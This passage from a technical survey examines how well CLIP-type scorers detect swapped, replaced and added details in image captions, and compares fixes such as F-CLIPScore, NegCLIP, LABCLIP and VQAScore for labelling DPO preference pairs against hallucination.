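Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a large benchmark of such errors. Its images come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which annotators have marked objects, their attributes and their relations. For each test case, they picked two objects of reasonable size, cropped the photograph to the smallest box that held both, and filled in a caption template. The attribution part has 28,748 cases, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" paired with "the open cat and the crouched door". The relation part has 23,937 cases, such as "the horse is eating the grass" paired with "the grass is eating the horse". In both parts the scorer chooses between two captions, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

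On attribution, CLIP ViT-B/32 chose correctly in 62% of cases. BLIP and XVLM, which can process image and text together, reached 88% and 87%.

CLIP's average accuracy on relations was 59% when each relation counted equally, the same as BLIP's. XVLM scored 73% and FLAVA 24%. If each case counted equally instead, CLIP's accuracy would be about 51%, because "to the left of" and "to the right of" make up almost two-thirds of the cases and CLIP was right on 49% of them. It did no better on some other common relations, such as "wearing", where it was right on 47% of 949 cases.

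A third part of ARO mixes a correct caption with four scrambled versions of it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. CLIP picked the correct caption 46% of the time on COCO and 59% on Flickr30K. These results have a simpler explanation than sensitivity to word order.

### Wrong captions that need no image to reject

A wrong caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" can be rejected without looking at the image, because it is implausible. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters on ARO and two similar benchmarks. They had two text-only models choose the captions, one that judges plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

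The flaw makes the older benchmarks too easy. A scorer can gain points on them by favouring sensible sentences, so a high score proves little about how well it matches words to a picture. CLIP's low scores on attribution and relations remain valid, since it did badly even though it could have used this shortcut. The flaw does undermine the 46% and 59% results on scrambled captions, along with many reported gains from training scorers on swapped captions.

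To remove the giveaway, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions for COCO images and checked by hand that each was false. They then dropped cases until neither text-only model could do better than chance. In one swap, a man swinging a tennis racket in front of a group of people becomes a group swinging a racket in front of a man. The benchmark has 7,512 cases with two captions each.

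| Error in the wrong caption | Cases | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | LAION ViT-H/14 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | 1,652 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Replaced attribute | 788 | 79 | 85 | 99 |
| Replaced relation | 1,406 | 65 | 72 | 97 |
| Swapped objects | 246 | 60 | 67 | 99 |
| Swapped attributes | 666 | 62 | 73 | 100 |
| Added object | 2,062 | 78 | 92 | 99 |
| Added attribute | 692 | 72 | 86 | 99 |

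The figures are percentages of correct choices. LAION's model, trained on two billion pairs, has the same design as the scorer that produced the CLIP-DPO labels. Larger models and more training data improve almost all the results, but none of the 17 models reached 75% on either kind of swap.

The scorer therefore does treat captions partly as bags of words. Its accuracy on swapped attributes is 62%, which is clearly above chance, so a policy can still learn something from these labels on average. At the start of DPO training, the average push towards the right caption is proportional to the accuracy minus one half. This is 0.12 for swapped attributes and 0.44 for replaced objects, so a swap pair contributes a little over a quarter as much as a replacement pair. This calculation assumes that the wrong labels are random. If the scorer always favours orange vests over black ones, whatever the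 picture, the policy will learn the same preference.

Replaced relations are nearly as hard for the scorer to detect as swaps, even though each replacement introduces a new word. In terms of the toy model, the image embedding has too small a component along words like "standing". The kind of word replaced matters as much as whether the error is a replacement or a swap.

For added objects, OpenAI's model scores 78%, close to the 83% from the CLIP-DPO probe and far above the 41% that Kargi and colleagues measured with their half-true captions. Both benchmarks draw on COCO, so the bias towards additions evidently depends a good deal on how the additions are written.

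### Two images, two captions, one set of words

There is another way to rule out blind guessing, which is to give each caption a picture that it fits. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, had four experts put together 400 examples, each with two images and two captions made of the same words. One caption describes some plants surrounding a lightbulb, for instance, and the other a lightbulb surrounding some plants. With $s(C,I)$ for the score of caption $C$ on image $I$, an example counts as correct for the *text score* if

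$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)$$

A model that ignores the images favours the same caption both times and gets one of the two comparisons wrong, so its text score is zero. The *image score* measures whether each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other one. The *group score* requires both the text and image comparisons to be correct. Random scoring would get 25% on each of the first two measures. It would get one in six on the group score, because the two correct pairings have to score highest of the four.

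None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested, including CLIP, did much better than chance. On the lightbulb example, only the large version of ViLLA succeeded, by a margin of 0.00013. The text score is the relevant measure for preference labels, because they come from comparing two captions for the same image.

Winoground tests more than word order, though. Some of its captions require an idiomatic reading, such as one that describes a picture of a zebra by saying it starts with Z and ends with A. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. With 400 examples, the benchmark is also too small to measure any one kind of error reliably. Its results confirm the weakness seen on ARO and SugarCrepe, but those two benchmarks better show how large the weakness is.

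### Left, right, on and under

Spatial relations need their own test because many are easy to guess from the objects alone. Mugs, for example, are photographed on tables far more often than under them. For *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) therefore took 820 photographs of household objects, showing each pair in four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Two further sets, of 2,687 and 1,451 photographs, come from existing collections and have two captions per image.

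| Test | Guessing | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | XVLM 16M | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What's Up (4 options) | 25.0 | 31.0 | 26.1 | 41.9 | 100.0 |
| COCO-spatial (2 options) | 50.0 | 47.4 | 49.5 | 65.0 | 97.3 |
| GQA-spatial (2 options) | 50.0 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 58.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 98.8 |

The two CLIP models do no better than guessing on these tests. XVLM has the highest accuracy of any model without further fine-tuning, at 55.0%, and Kamath and colleagues suggest that this is because it was trained with boxes around individual objects. Liu and colleagues mistakenly give 55.0% as the accuracy of various CLIP encoders.

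All of these errors are replacements, so bag-of-words bias cannot explain the result. As a control, Kamath and colleagues edited photographs of 25 objects so that each appeared in red, yellow, green and blue. Four CLIP-type models picked the right colour 100% of the time, compared with 31% for the prepositions. Image embeddings evidently encode colour in a way that matches the words for it, at least when the picture contains one main object.

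Web captions may be the reason CLIP handles spatial relations poorly. In LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs, Kamath and colleagues found spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of captions. When captions do contain them, "left" may mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture, and in phrases like "a house above water", the preposition is predictable from the nouns. OpenAI trained its CLIP on other data, which probably have the same shortcomings.

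When the two responses in a preference pair differ in whether they say "left" or "right", the label is no better than chance, while for swapped attributes it is slightly better.

### Negation, counting and rewording

The toy model predicts that the scorer will handle negation poorly. "A dog without a leash" contains the word "leash", so its score is close to that of "a dog with a leash". The false statement that the dog isn't wearing a vest would score about as well as the true statement that it is. A policy that correctly says something is absent would even tend to score lower for it, since the image embedding has little component along the absent thing. SugarCrepe omits negated captions because the word "not" would reveal which captions are wrong.

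A wrong number, such as "three dogs" in place of "two dogs", is a replacement error. The scorer can detect it only if the image embedding encodes the number of dogs as well as their presence.

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, cite earlier studies for CLIP's known weaknesses with negation and counting. In their own experiments, they ranked about a million video frames by similarity to each of 190 search queries, then altered the queries and compared the rankings. Cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords changed the ranking considerably, while shuffling its words had a smaller effect. Synonyms and paraphrases changed it a great deal, though they were meant to preserve the meaning. Even a full stop at the end of the query changed the ranking.

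This sensitivity to wording is likely to affect preference labels too, although they involve ranking texts for an image rather than images for a text. Two sampled responses differ in phrasing throughout, so if a harmless synonym changes the score more than a swapped colour does, the label will depend more on phrasing than on whether the colour is right.

### The binding is there, but the two encoders store it differently

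*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found that CLIP's embeddings do record which colour belongs to which object. The tests used computer-generated scenes of two objects, either coloured geometric shapes or animals with varying attributes. However, when CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, it was right in only 50% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset.

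They then looked at the image and text embeddings separately. For each object, such as the cube, they trained one linear classifier to predict the object's colour from the image embedding alone and another to predict it from the text embedding alone, keeping CLIP frozen. The combinations of object and colour in the test set were absent from the training set, so the classifiers could not succeed by memorizing them.

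| Dataset | Guessing | From image embedding | From text embedding | Choosing between right and swapped caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (shapes) | 12% | 96% | 100% | 58% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 25% | 99% | 99% | 53% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals) | 12% | 95% | 100% | 50% |

The guessing accuracy in this table is for the classifiers. Guessing between two captions would be correct 50% of the time. In PUG:SPAR, an object's attributes depend on whether it is on the left or the right, which gives the classifier a shortcut. Koishigarina and colleagues made PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut.

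A classifier of this kind can score well even when the embeddings don't link attributes to objects, because it has hundreds of dimensions to use. To check for this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to register which attributes occur without linking them to objects. Classifiers still reached 66% accuracy on the image embeddings from these encoders and 85% on the text embeddings. The evidence for binding is therefore how far accuracy exceeds these baselines, which is a large margin for images and a modest one for text.

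Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Each picture showed many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained a single red sphere, which only its combination of colour and shape distinguished from the other objects. A linear classifier on the image embedding detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with as many as 35 objects in the scene, but comparing the picture with captions did no better than chance.

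How can both embeddings contain the information and their cosine miss it? Suppose each embedding has one part that records which features occur and another, in separate directions, that records which attribute belongs to which object. The cosine is then a sum of two products:

$$\cos(c,v)=v_{\text{features}}\cdot c_{\text{features}}+v_{\text{binding}}\cdot c_{\text{binding}}$$

A swap changes only $c_{\text{binding}}$. If the image and text encoders store the binding along unrelated directions, the second product stays near zero whatever the caption, and the score barely changes. Koishigarina and colleagues found something close to this. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image classifiers and those of the text classifiers was 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three datasets. The contrastive loss was already low without alignment, so training did not have to produce it. A learned linear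 re-mapping of the text embeddings raises the similarity to between 0.65 and 0.78, so one can repair the defect without retraining the encoders.

The finding is limited to synthetic scenes, where the classifiers' accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes. It also covers only attributes, and image embeddings may hold less information about spatial relations. Kamath and colleagues took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted that of a mug under the table, and added that of a bowl under the table. If "on" and "under" had consistent directions, the result should be closest to the embedding of a bowl on the table. This happened in 9% of cases, compared with 61% for the same test with colours. A trained classifier might still find the spatial information, but a simple re-mapping is less likely to.

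### Rereading the CLIP-DPO probe

Given these results, the probe that Ouali and colleagues ran before training offers no evidence that CLIP can detect swaps, such as telling a black dog in an orange vest from an orange dog in a black one. Their examples of a relation error and an attribute error are both replacements. GPT-4 may have written some swaps too, since its instructions were only to alter attributes or relations, but Ouali and colleagues don't report how many.

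On SugarCrepe, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 got 65% of replaced relations right. If the probe's lowest rate, 59%, is for relations, it would be consistent with a true rate of 65%. CLIP-DPO's improvements on "relations" could come largely from replaced verbs and postures, while the policy's word order remains as unreliable as before.

### How often policies make these errors

These weaknesses matter little if policies rarely make such mistakes. The probe suggests indirectly that they might make them, since LLaVA-1.5's likelihoods were most often wrong on relations, where the scorer is weak. But GPT-4 wrote the errors in the probe, and LLaVA would not necessarily write a caption just because it assigns that caption a high likelihood.

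Two other results come from models that produce text themselves. Koishigarina and colleagues cite an experiment in which LLaVA-1.5 did poorly at finding an object defined only by its combination of features, although the embeddings from its CLIP image encoder contain that information. A version of BLIP fine-tuned to answer questions about images averaged 56% on the three spatial tests of Kamath and colleagues, despite coming close to human accuracy on VQAv2, a standard question-answering benchmark. Both experiments were designed to provoke errors, so neither measures how often the models make such errors in ordinary descriptions.

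The rate matters because the share of correct labels is an average over error types, weighted by how often each type distinguishes the two responses of a pair. Take the SugarCrepe accuracies of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and two invented policies:

| Error type | Accuracy of label | Share of pairs, policy A | Share of pairs, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | 94% | 80% | 40% |
| Replaced attribute | 79% | 10% | 20% |
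| Replaced relation | 65% | 7% | 25% |
| Swapped attributes | 62% | 3% | 15% |
| All pairs | | 90% correct | 79% correct |

For policy A, the scorer mislabels one pair in ten, and its inability to detect wrong arrangements has little effect. For policy B, it mislabels one in five, and two-thirds of the wrong labels involve relations and swaps. Training would probably still reduce hallucination overall for both policies, but policy B's remaining errors would increasingly be of the kinds that the scorer can't detect.

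To find out which case applies, one can take a few hundred errors from the policy's own descriptions and sort them by hand into additions, replacements, swaps, wrong counts and wrong positions. One can then add the common types to the earlier test of the scorer on the policy's own mistakes. If there are too few natural swaps, one can make more by exchanging two attributes in a correct sentence. As in SugarCrepe, one should discard any sentence that a reader would reject without seeing the image. Where suitable photographs exist, Winoground's design is safer still. It tests both sentences against two images, each matching one sentence, so a scorer that scores one sentence higher regardless of the image will fail on one of them.

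## Choosing or repairing the scorer

If a scorer does badly on these tests, one can download a better one, compute the score differently, train the scorer further, or replace it with a model that processes image and text together. These options are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, and each leaves some kinds of error undetected.

### A stronger scorer off the shelf

Ouali and colleagues tried four scorers in CLIP-DPO, each time training MobileVLM-v2 1.7B on the resulting preference pairs.

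| Scorer | Image classification | General benchmarks | AMBER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before preference training) | 33.9 | 64.2 | 81.4 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 42.3 | 63.0 | 79.8 |
| ViT-H/14, trained on LAION-2B | 44.2 | 63.7 | 84.3 |
| SigLIP-L/16 | 43.9 | 63.2 | 85.0 |
| ViT-H/14 DFN, trained on DFN-5B | 43.7 | 63.8 | 85.3 |

With OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as the scorer, preference training made the policy 1.6 points worse on AMBER than it was before. The training still improved classification, where the policy only has to name the main object in a picture. Ouali and colleagues describe their method as generally robust to the choice of scorer, with ViT-L/14 as a notable exception, but they don't mention that training with ViT-L/14 made the policy worse on AMBER.

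They report one result per scorer, without error bars. In another experiment, they varied the loss function and $\beta$, and AMBER scores ranged from 83.1 to 85.3, which gives some idea of how much the scores vary for reasons other than the choice of scorer. The three stronger scorers all fall within that range, so there is little reason to prefer one over the others, but the weakest scorer's 79.8 is well below it. Part of that gap could come from the filters, which drop captions and pairs below fixed similarity thresholds. Scorers produce different ranges of scores, so the same thresholds would keep different numbers of pairs.

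Even the best scorer improved only one of the two components of this policy's AMBER score. $F_1$ on the yes/no questions rose from 66.5 to 74.9, but CHAIR got slightly worse, from 3.8 to 4.2, and the share of descriptions with a hallucination rose from 8.9% to 10.8%. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, CHAIR did improve. For the OpenAI scorer, only the overall AMBER score is available. If CHAIR was again about 4, $F_1$ must have fallen to about 64.

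The earlier tests gave reason to avoid this scorer. It scores 20 points below SigLIP-L/16 on OHD-Caps, and below LAION's ViT-H/14 on every type of error in SugarCrepe. Sharing an encoder with the policy may also be a problem, since MobileVLM-v2 uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as its image encoder too. If that encoder loses some detail of the picture, the policy and the scorer both lack it, so the labels can't correct the policy's mistakes about it. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of the shared encoder from that of the scorer's general weakness.

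All four scorers date from 2023 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't cover newer encoders such as Google's SigLIP 2 (2025). Some recent work still uses older encoders, including *DA-DPO* (2026), which applies OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model to preference pairs that already have labels. A newer encoder of the same design should be better at recognizing objects, but it still reduces the picture and the text to one vector each, so it should be tested on swaps before use.

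### Scoring the nouns separately

Oh and Hwang leave the scorer as it is and change what it scores. Their F-CLIPScore uses a parser, spaCy, to extract the $N$ nouns $n_1,\dots,n_N$ from a caption $s$, and averages the score of the whole caption with the scores of the single nouns:

$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s)=\frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

With OpenAI's ViT-L, this raised OHD-Caps accuracy from 22.6% to 62.2% on both COCO and Flickr30K, and from 12.4% to 46.6% on NoCaps. Under the earlier model with independent noise for each caption, the rise from 22.6% to 62.2% corresponds to ranking about 95% of single pairs correctly, up from about 80%. The extra computation is small, because the image needs only one embedding and the text encoder can process all the nouns in one batch.

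The earlier example of the dog in the vest shows where the gain comes from. The similarity scores are invented but realistic in size: 26 for "dog", 23 for "vest", 21 for "grass" and 17 for "ball", which is not in the picture.

| Caption | Whole caption | F-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| A black dog in an orange vest standing on grass | 30.0 | 25.00 |
| The same, with a small orange ball near its feet | 30.5 | 23.50 |
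| An orange dog in a black vest standing on grass | 29.9 | 24.98 |
| A black dog standing on grass | 28.5 | 25.17 |
| A black dog | 27.5 | 26.75 |

(The example leaves out "feet" for simplicity.) The plain score is higher for the caption with the invented ball. F-CLIPScore corrects this because it also scores "ball" separately, which lowers the average. But the true caption scores lower than a version that leaves out the vest, and both score lower than "A black dog".

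The formula shows why. If an extra noun scores $n$ and changes the score of the whole caption by $\delta$, F-CLIPScore rises only when

$$n+\delta>\text{F-CLIPScore}(s)$$

For the vest, $23+1.5=24.5$, which is less than 25.17, so mentioning it lowers the score even though the vest is in the image. The same will happen with many small or inconspicuous objects. A policy that learns from such labels could reduce its hallucinations by describing less.

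Results on OHD-Caps suggest that F-CLIPScore does not always favour omission. Some of the benchmark's wrong captions leave objects out, so a score that always favoured omission would do badly, but F-CLIPScore succeeds on most COCO images. The preference for omission is probably stronger in long descriptions, which contain more minor objects, as well as nouns like "background" and "variety" that barely match any picture. However, the noun terms also let the score cover the part of a long description that exceeds the text encoder's limit.

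The noun terms don't help with attributes or word order. The two captions with swapped colours contain the same nouns, so the noun terms cancel, leaving only the small difference between the whole-caption scores, divided by four. The ranking stays the same, but the score gap shrinks, so a threshold on it would be more likely to discard the pair.

One might hope to fix this by scoring phrases such as "black dog" and "orange vest" instead of bare nouns. In the toy model with one vector per word, that doesn't help with swaps, because the two captions' phrase scores have the same sum:

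$$\frac{v_{\text{black}}+v_{\text{dog}}}{\sqrt2}+\frac{v_{\text{orange}}+v_{\text{vest}}}{\sqrt2}=\frac{v_{\text{orange}}+v_{\text{dog}}}{\sqrt2}+\frac{v_{\text{black}}+v_{\text{vest}}}{\sqrt2}$$

### Fine-tuning on swapped captions

To make a scorer sensitive to word order, one has to train it on examples where word order matters. NegCLIP, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, does this with hard negatives. For every caption in a batch it adds a wrong one, made by swapping two noun phrases, nouns, adjectives, adverbs or verb phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes, for instance, "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". The image side of the loss then includes a set $H$ of hard negatives in the denominator:

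$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)+\sum_{h\in H}\exp(s_{ih}/\tau)}$$

With swapped captions in the batch, a scorer that gives a caption and its swapped version the same score has a loss of at least $\log 2$ on every image, rather than on one image in 10,000. The text side of the loss excludes the swapped captions because they have no matching image. NegCLIP also adds similar images to each batch, choosing at random from the three nearest neighbours of each image.

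Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 in this way on COCO. Koishigarina and colleagues later compared the fine-tuned model with the original CLIP and their own method, LABCLIP, discussed below. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | LABCLIP, trained on COCO | LABCLIP, trained on CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attribution | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
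| ARO, relation | 63 | 81 | 82 | 78 |
| ARO, scrambled COCO captions | 48 | 86 | 81 | 73 |
| SugarCrepe, added | 73 | 87 | 81 | 83 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 80 | 85 | 82 | 80 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 62 | 75 | 74 | 68 |

NegCLIP gains 38 points on scrambled captions but only 13 on SugarCrepe's swaps. Much of the larger gain probably reflects a preference for grammatical sentences. The 13-point gain is more trustworthy, and for swaps it would roughly double the average push towards the correct caption at the start of DPO, from 0.12 to 0.25.

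Studies disagree on how much this harms general recognition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no substantial loss on other tasks, but Liu and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object categories, from 63.3% for the original CLIP to 55.7% for NegCLIP. Accuracy was lower still, at 40.4%, for CE-CLIP, the model from *Contrasting Intra-Modal and Ranking Cross-Modal Hard Negatives to Enhance Visio-Linguistic Compositional Understanding* (2023). On ARO, CE-CLIP separates correct from wrong captions by a wider margin than NegCLIP does, both in the similarity score and between the text embeddings. Averaged over the six datasets that Liu and colleagues list, the original CLIP gets 65.6%, NegCLIP 59.5% and CE-CLIP 55.8% (their table swaps the last two averages).

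This is a serious drawback in a scorer, since most preference pairs differ in which objects they mention. CE-CLIP gets 52.8% on the COCO part of OHD-Caps but only 23.4% on the NoCaps part. Both models were trained on COCO captions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that CE-CLIP may have partly memorized the correct ones. A scorer fine-tuned this way could give better preference labels for colours in everyday photographs but worse ones for unusual objects.

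### Fine-tuning on invented objects

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the kind of error their benchmark tests. They took 8,000 images each from COCO and Flickr30K and had GPT-4 write the same 27 types of wrong caption as for the test set. Besides adding these to the contrastive loss, they used two margin terms. With $s^+$ for the score of the true caption, $s^{\text{neg}}$ for that of an altered version and $s^-$ for that of another image's caption, these are

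$$\mathcal L_1=\max(0,\,2-s^{+}+s^{*}),\qquad \mathcal L_2=\max(0,\,2-s^{\text{neg}}+s^{-})$$

where $s^*$ is the score of any wrong caption. The term $\mathcal L_1$ keeps the true caption ahead of all wrong ones, while $\mathcal L_2$ keeps altered captions ahead of unrelated ones, since most of what they describe is in the picture.

On OHD-Caps, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 82.5% for ViT-B/32 and from 23.3% to 88.8% for ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. The contrastive loss with the added captions reached 80.1% without the margin terms, so those terms contributed little. The gain carried over to NoCaps (82.0%), unlike CE-CLIP's. Average classification accuracy barely changed, but the larger model's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 72.8% on ImageNet and from 52.4% to 43.6% on traffic signs. Oh and Hwang repeated the training in three hours on one H100 graphics card. Scoring a caption takes the same amount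 of compute after training as before.

Oh and Hwang give two reasons to doubt that the tuned scorer now checks objects against the picture. They observed that it tended to choose captions with replaced objects, like the two dogs in place of the two children. This fits the training data, in which most wrong captions add something and few exchange one object for another. They also tried F-CLIPScore as an additional training loss. It changed accuracy by only about a point, so they suspect that the model may already have overfitted to the dataset.

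A text-only shortcut could explain such overfitting. People wrote the true captions in OHD-Caps and GPT-4 produced the wrong ones, so a scorer can do well by recognizing edited sentences. Oh and Hwang found that fine-tuning changed the text embeddings of hallucinated and correct captions differently, but changed the image embeddings in much the same way whether or not the original CLIP had answered correctly. Training on only 160 images also raised ViT-L/14 from 20% to 60%, and that seems too few images to learn what many objects look like.

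On a more favourable reading, a few examples may be enough to make the score use information already in the embeddings. That information must be there, because F-CLIPScore reaches 62% on COCO without training. Having GPT-4 reword the true captions without changing their meaning could distinguish the two explanations. If the tuned scorer then ranks them much lower, it is responding to style. A scorer that relies on GPT-4's style can't use it to tell responses apart in preference data, because the policy writes both.

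### A linear map on the text embeddings

If the image and text embeddings both record which colour belongs to which object, but along different directions, one can leave the encoders alone and turn one set of directions towards the other. LABCLIP, the method of Koishigarina and colleagues, multiplies the text embedding by a learned matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image embedding:

$$\text{score}(c,v)=v\cdot(A\,c)$$

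Training starts with $A$ as the identity matrix, which gives the original score, and uses a contrastive loss with swapped captions, as NegCLIP does. For ViT-B/32, $A$ has 512 × 512 entries, or about 262,000 parameters, compared with 151 million for the whole model. On simple synthetic scenes, training took less than a hundredth as long as training NegCLIP. Scoring a caption takes one extra matrix multiplication, and existing image embeddings remain usable.

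On synthetic scenes with two objects, the map raised the accuracy of choosing between a correct and a swapped caption from 50–58% to 94–97%. Accuracy was lower on real photographs. LABCLIP trained on COCO scored 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps, against 75% for NegCLIP. When trained on CC3M, a collection of three million web captions, it scored 68% on swaps and no better than CLIP on replacements. Since SugarCrepe also uses COCO photographs, the 68% is a better guide to LABCLIP's accuracy when the policy describes other kinds of pictures.

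The map can only use what the embeddings contain. LABCLIP is no better than CLIP at spatial relations unless its training data include them, and it is slightly worse at classifying single objects. It also depends on the same artificial swaps as NegCLIP, so it can learn the same bias toward natural sentences. The formula makes this bias easy to learn because $A\,c$ need not have length 1. A caption can score higher just because its mapped vector is longer, and that length depends only on the text. Scaling $A\,c$ to length 1 removes this particular source of bias.

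### Matching heads and VQAScore

A model with a matching head, such as BLIP or BLIP2, relates the caption's words to parts of the image before computing a single score. It can therefore in principle check whether "orange" applies to the dog or the vest, which may be why BLIP does much better than CLIP on ARO's attribution test.

A matching head such as BLIP's does less well on relations than on attributes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that BLIP is right on 66% of spatial relations and 56% of verbs, while CLIP is right on 56% and 61%. A matching head would clearly improve labels on colours and materials, but it may be no better than CLIP for labels on actions.

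VQAScore uses a model that generates text. As *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) defines it, one inserts the caption into a fixed question and takes the model's probability of answering "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}=P(\text{“Yes”}\mid \text{image},\ \text{“Does this figure show ‘\{caption\}’? Please answer yes or no.”})$$

One pass through the model gives the probability of a "yes" answer, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. Because this probability is continuous, it can rank two captions even if the model would answer "yes" to both.

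*Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (2024) reports that VQAScore with the CLIP-FlanT5 model set a new record on Winoground, where CLIP did little better than chance. AIhub's *VQAScore* (2024) also describes the method as strong on attribute bindings, relations and counting, which CLIPScore struggles with. A project summary from Carnegie Mellon University reports that choosing the best of nine generated images by VQAScore raised human ratings significantly, while choosing by CLIPScore sometimes lowered them. *DEPICT* (2026) still uses nearly the same question about the whole caption as VQAScore, and combines the answer with answers to narrower questions.

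Most of this evidence concerns choosing an image for a text, whereas preference labels require choosing a text for an image. This is a problem because the model may score some captions higher than others regardless of the image. Winoground's text score tests for this, but with short, expert-written captions. VQAScore also checks only whether the figure shows what the caption describes, so "a dog" should get a "yes" just as the full correct caption should. Like F-CLIPScore, it therefore gives the policy little incentive to mention details, and it is safest for comparing responses of similar length and content.

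The other drawback is the amount of computation. A transformer uses about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. A 7-billion-parameter model like LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens, and with some 50 more for the question and caption, a pass takes about 9 trillion operations. A ViT-H/14 scorer with five captions per image uses about 0.12 trillion per caption, so the larger model takes roughly 70 times as much computation. If it can process the image once and reuse the result for all five captions, it takes about 20 times as much. Using a contrastive scorer to select candidate pairs, then running VQAScore only on those pairs, also reduces the computation.

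Using a model this large gives up much of the method's original appeal, which was that a small scorer could correct a large policy. If the scorer is the policy itself or a closely related model, it may also make the same mistakes.

### Regenerating the image from the caption

*Visual Fact Checker* (Ge, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scores a caption by comparing two images rather than text with an image. Its CLIP-Image-Score feeds the caption to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and takes the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the original picture and the generated one. If a caption mentions people in the background who aren't there, the generator will probably draw them, and the two pictures will differ. Omissions also tend to lower the score, because the generator fills the gap with something that may not match the original. This sensitivity to omissions is an advantage over F-CLIPScore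 and VQAScore.

In principle, the method could also detect swaps. CLIP's image embeddings record which colour belongs to which object, and comparing two image embeddings avoids the mismatch between the image and text encoders. But this only works if the generator draws an orange dog in a black vest when the caption describes one. Stable Diffusion XL encodes its prompts with CLIP text encoders, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite evidence that generators of this kind struggle with relations. These text encoders also reintroduce the limit on text length.

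The published results don't show that the detour helps. Ge and colleagues scored captions from six sources for 5,000 COCO images:

| Source of the captions | Similarity score | CLIP-Image-Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 30.11 | 70.79 |
| People (COCO annotators) | 30.36 | 71.21 |
| InstructBLIP | 31.45 | 72.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.08 | 73.24 |
| Kosmos-2 | 32.32 | 73.28 |
| VisualFactChecker | 32.90 | 73.61 |

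Both measures rank the six in the same order, with LLaVA-1.5, which hallucinates often, above human captions, which are short but mostly accurate. Detail seems to count for more than accuracy. These rankings use averages, so the measures could still disagree about individual captions, but part of any disagreement would be chance because each caption has only one generated picture. Ge and colleagues cite research suggesting that CLIP may not be ideal for comparing images with each other.

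CLIP-Image-Score is also the slowest option. If the generator takes two seconds per picture, scoring a million captions would take 23 days on one graphics card, compared with about four hours for CLIP ViT-B/32.

### No policy has yet learned from a repaired scorer

No one appears to have published a study of a policy trained on preference pairs labelled by NegCLIP, CE-CLIP, LABCLIP or the CLIP that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned. The effect of these repairs on preference training therefore has to be inferred from benchmarks.

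The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who retrained LLaVA-1.5 with their fine-tuned CLIP as its image encoder. $F_1$ on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 77.2 to 84.9, and accuracy on the relation questions rose from 57.4% to 64.3%. The share of free descriptions that contained an invented object fell only from 56.4% to 55.0%. Oh and Hwang object that accuracy on the COCO part of POPE fell from 85.4% to 81.2% in the same experiment, but the 81.2% looks like a misprint. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so the precision of 90.9% and recall of 85.1% in the same column imply an accuracy of about 88%.

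These results may not carry over to scorers, because an image encoder influences everything the policy generates, while a scorer only decides which of two responses is preferred. The missing experiment could follow CLIP-DPO's comparison of scorers, keeping the policy, the candidate captions and the number of pairs fixed, and labeling the pairs once with the original CLIP and once with the repaired one. AMBER's separate results for existence, attributes and relations would show whether a scorer that is better at swaps and relations produces a policy that is better at them too. The AMBER total could miss this because it gives relations little weight.

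## Building preference pairs by ranking captions: CLIP-DPO

CLIP-DPO trains a policy on preference pairs chosen almost entirely by a contrastive scorer. Ouali and colleagues took images from a fine-tuning dataset, had small vision-language models write several captions for each, and ranked the captions with CLIP ViT-H/14 DFN. They then paired a high-ranking caption with a low-ranking caption of the same image and used the pairs for ordinary DPO. The scorer has none of the fixes described above, so the method relies on filters to remove its least reliable rankings.

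### Captions and questions for 2.9 million images

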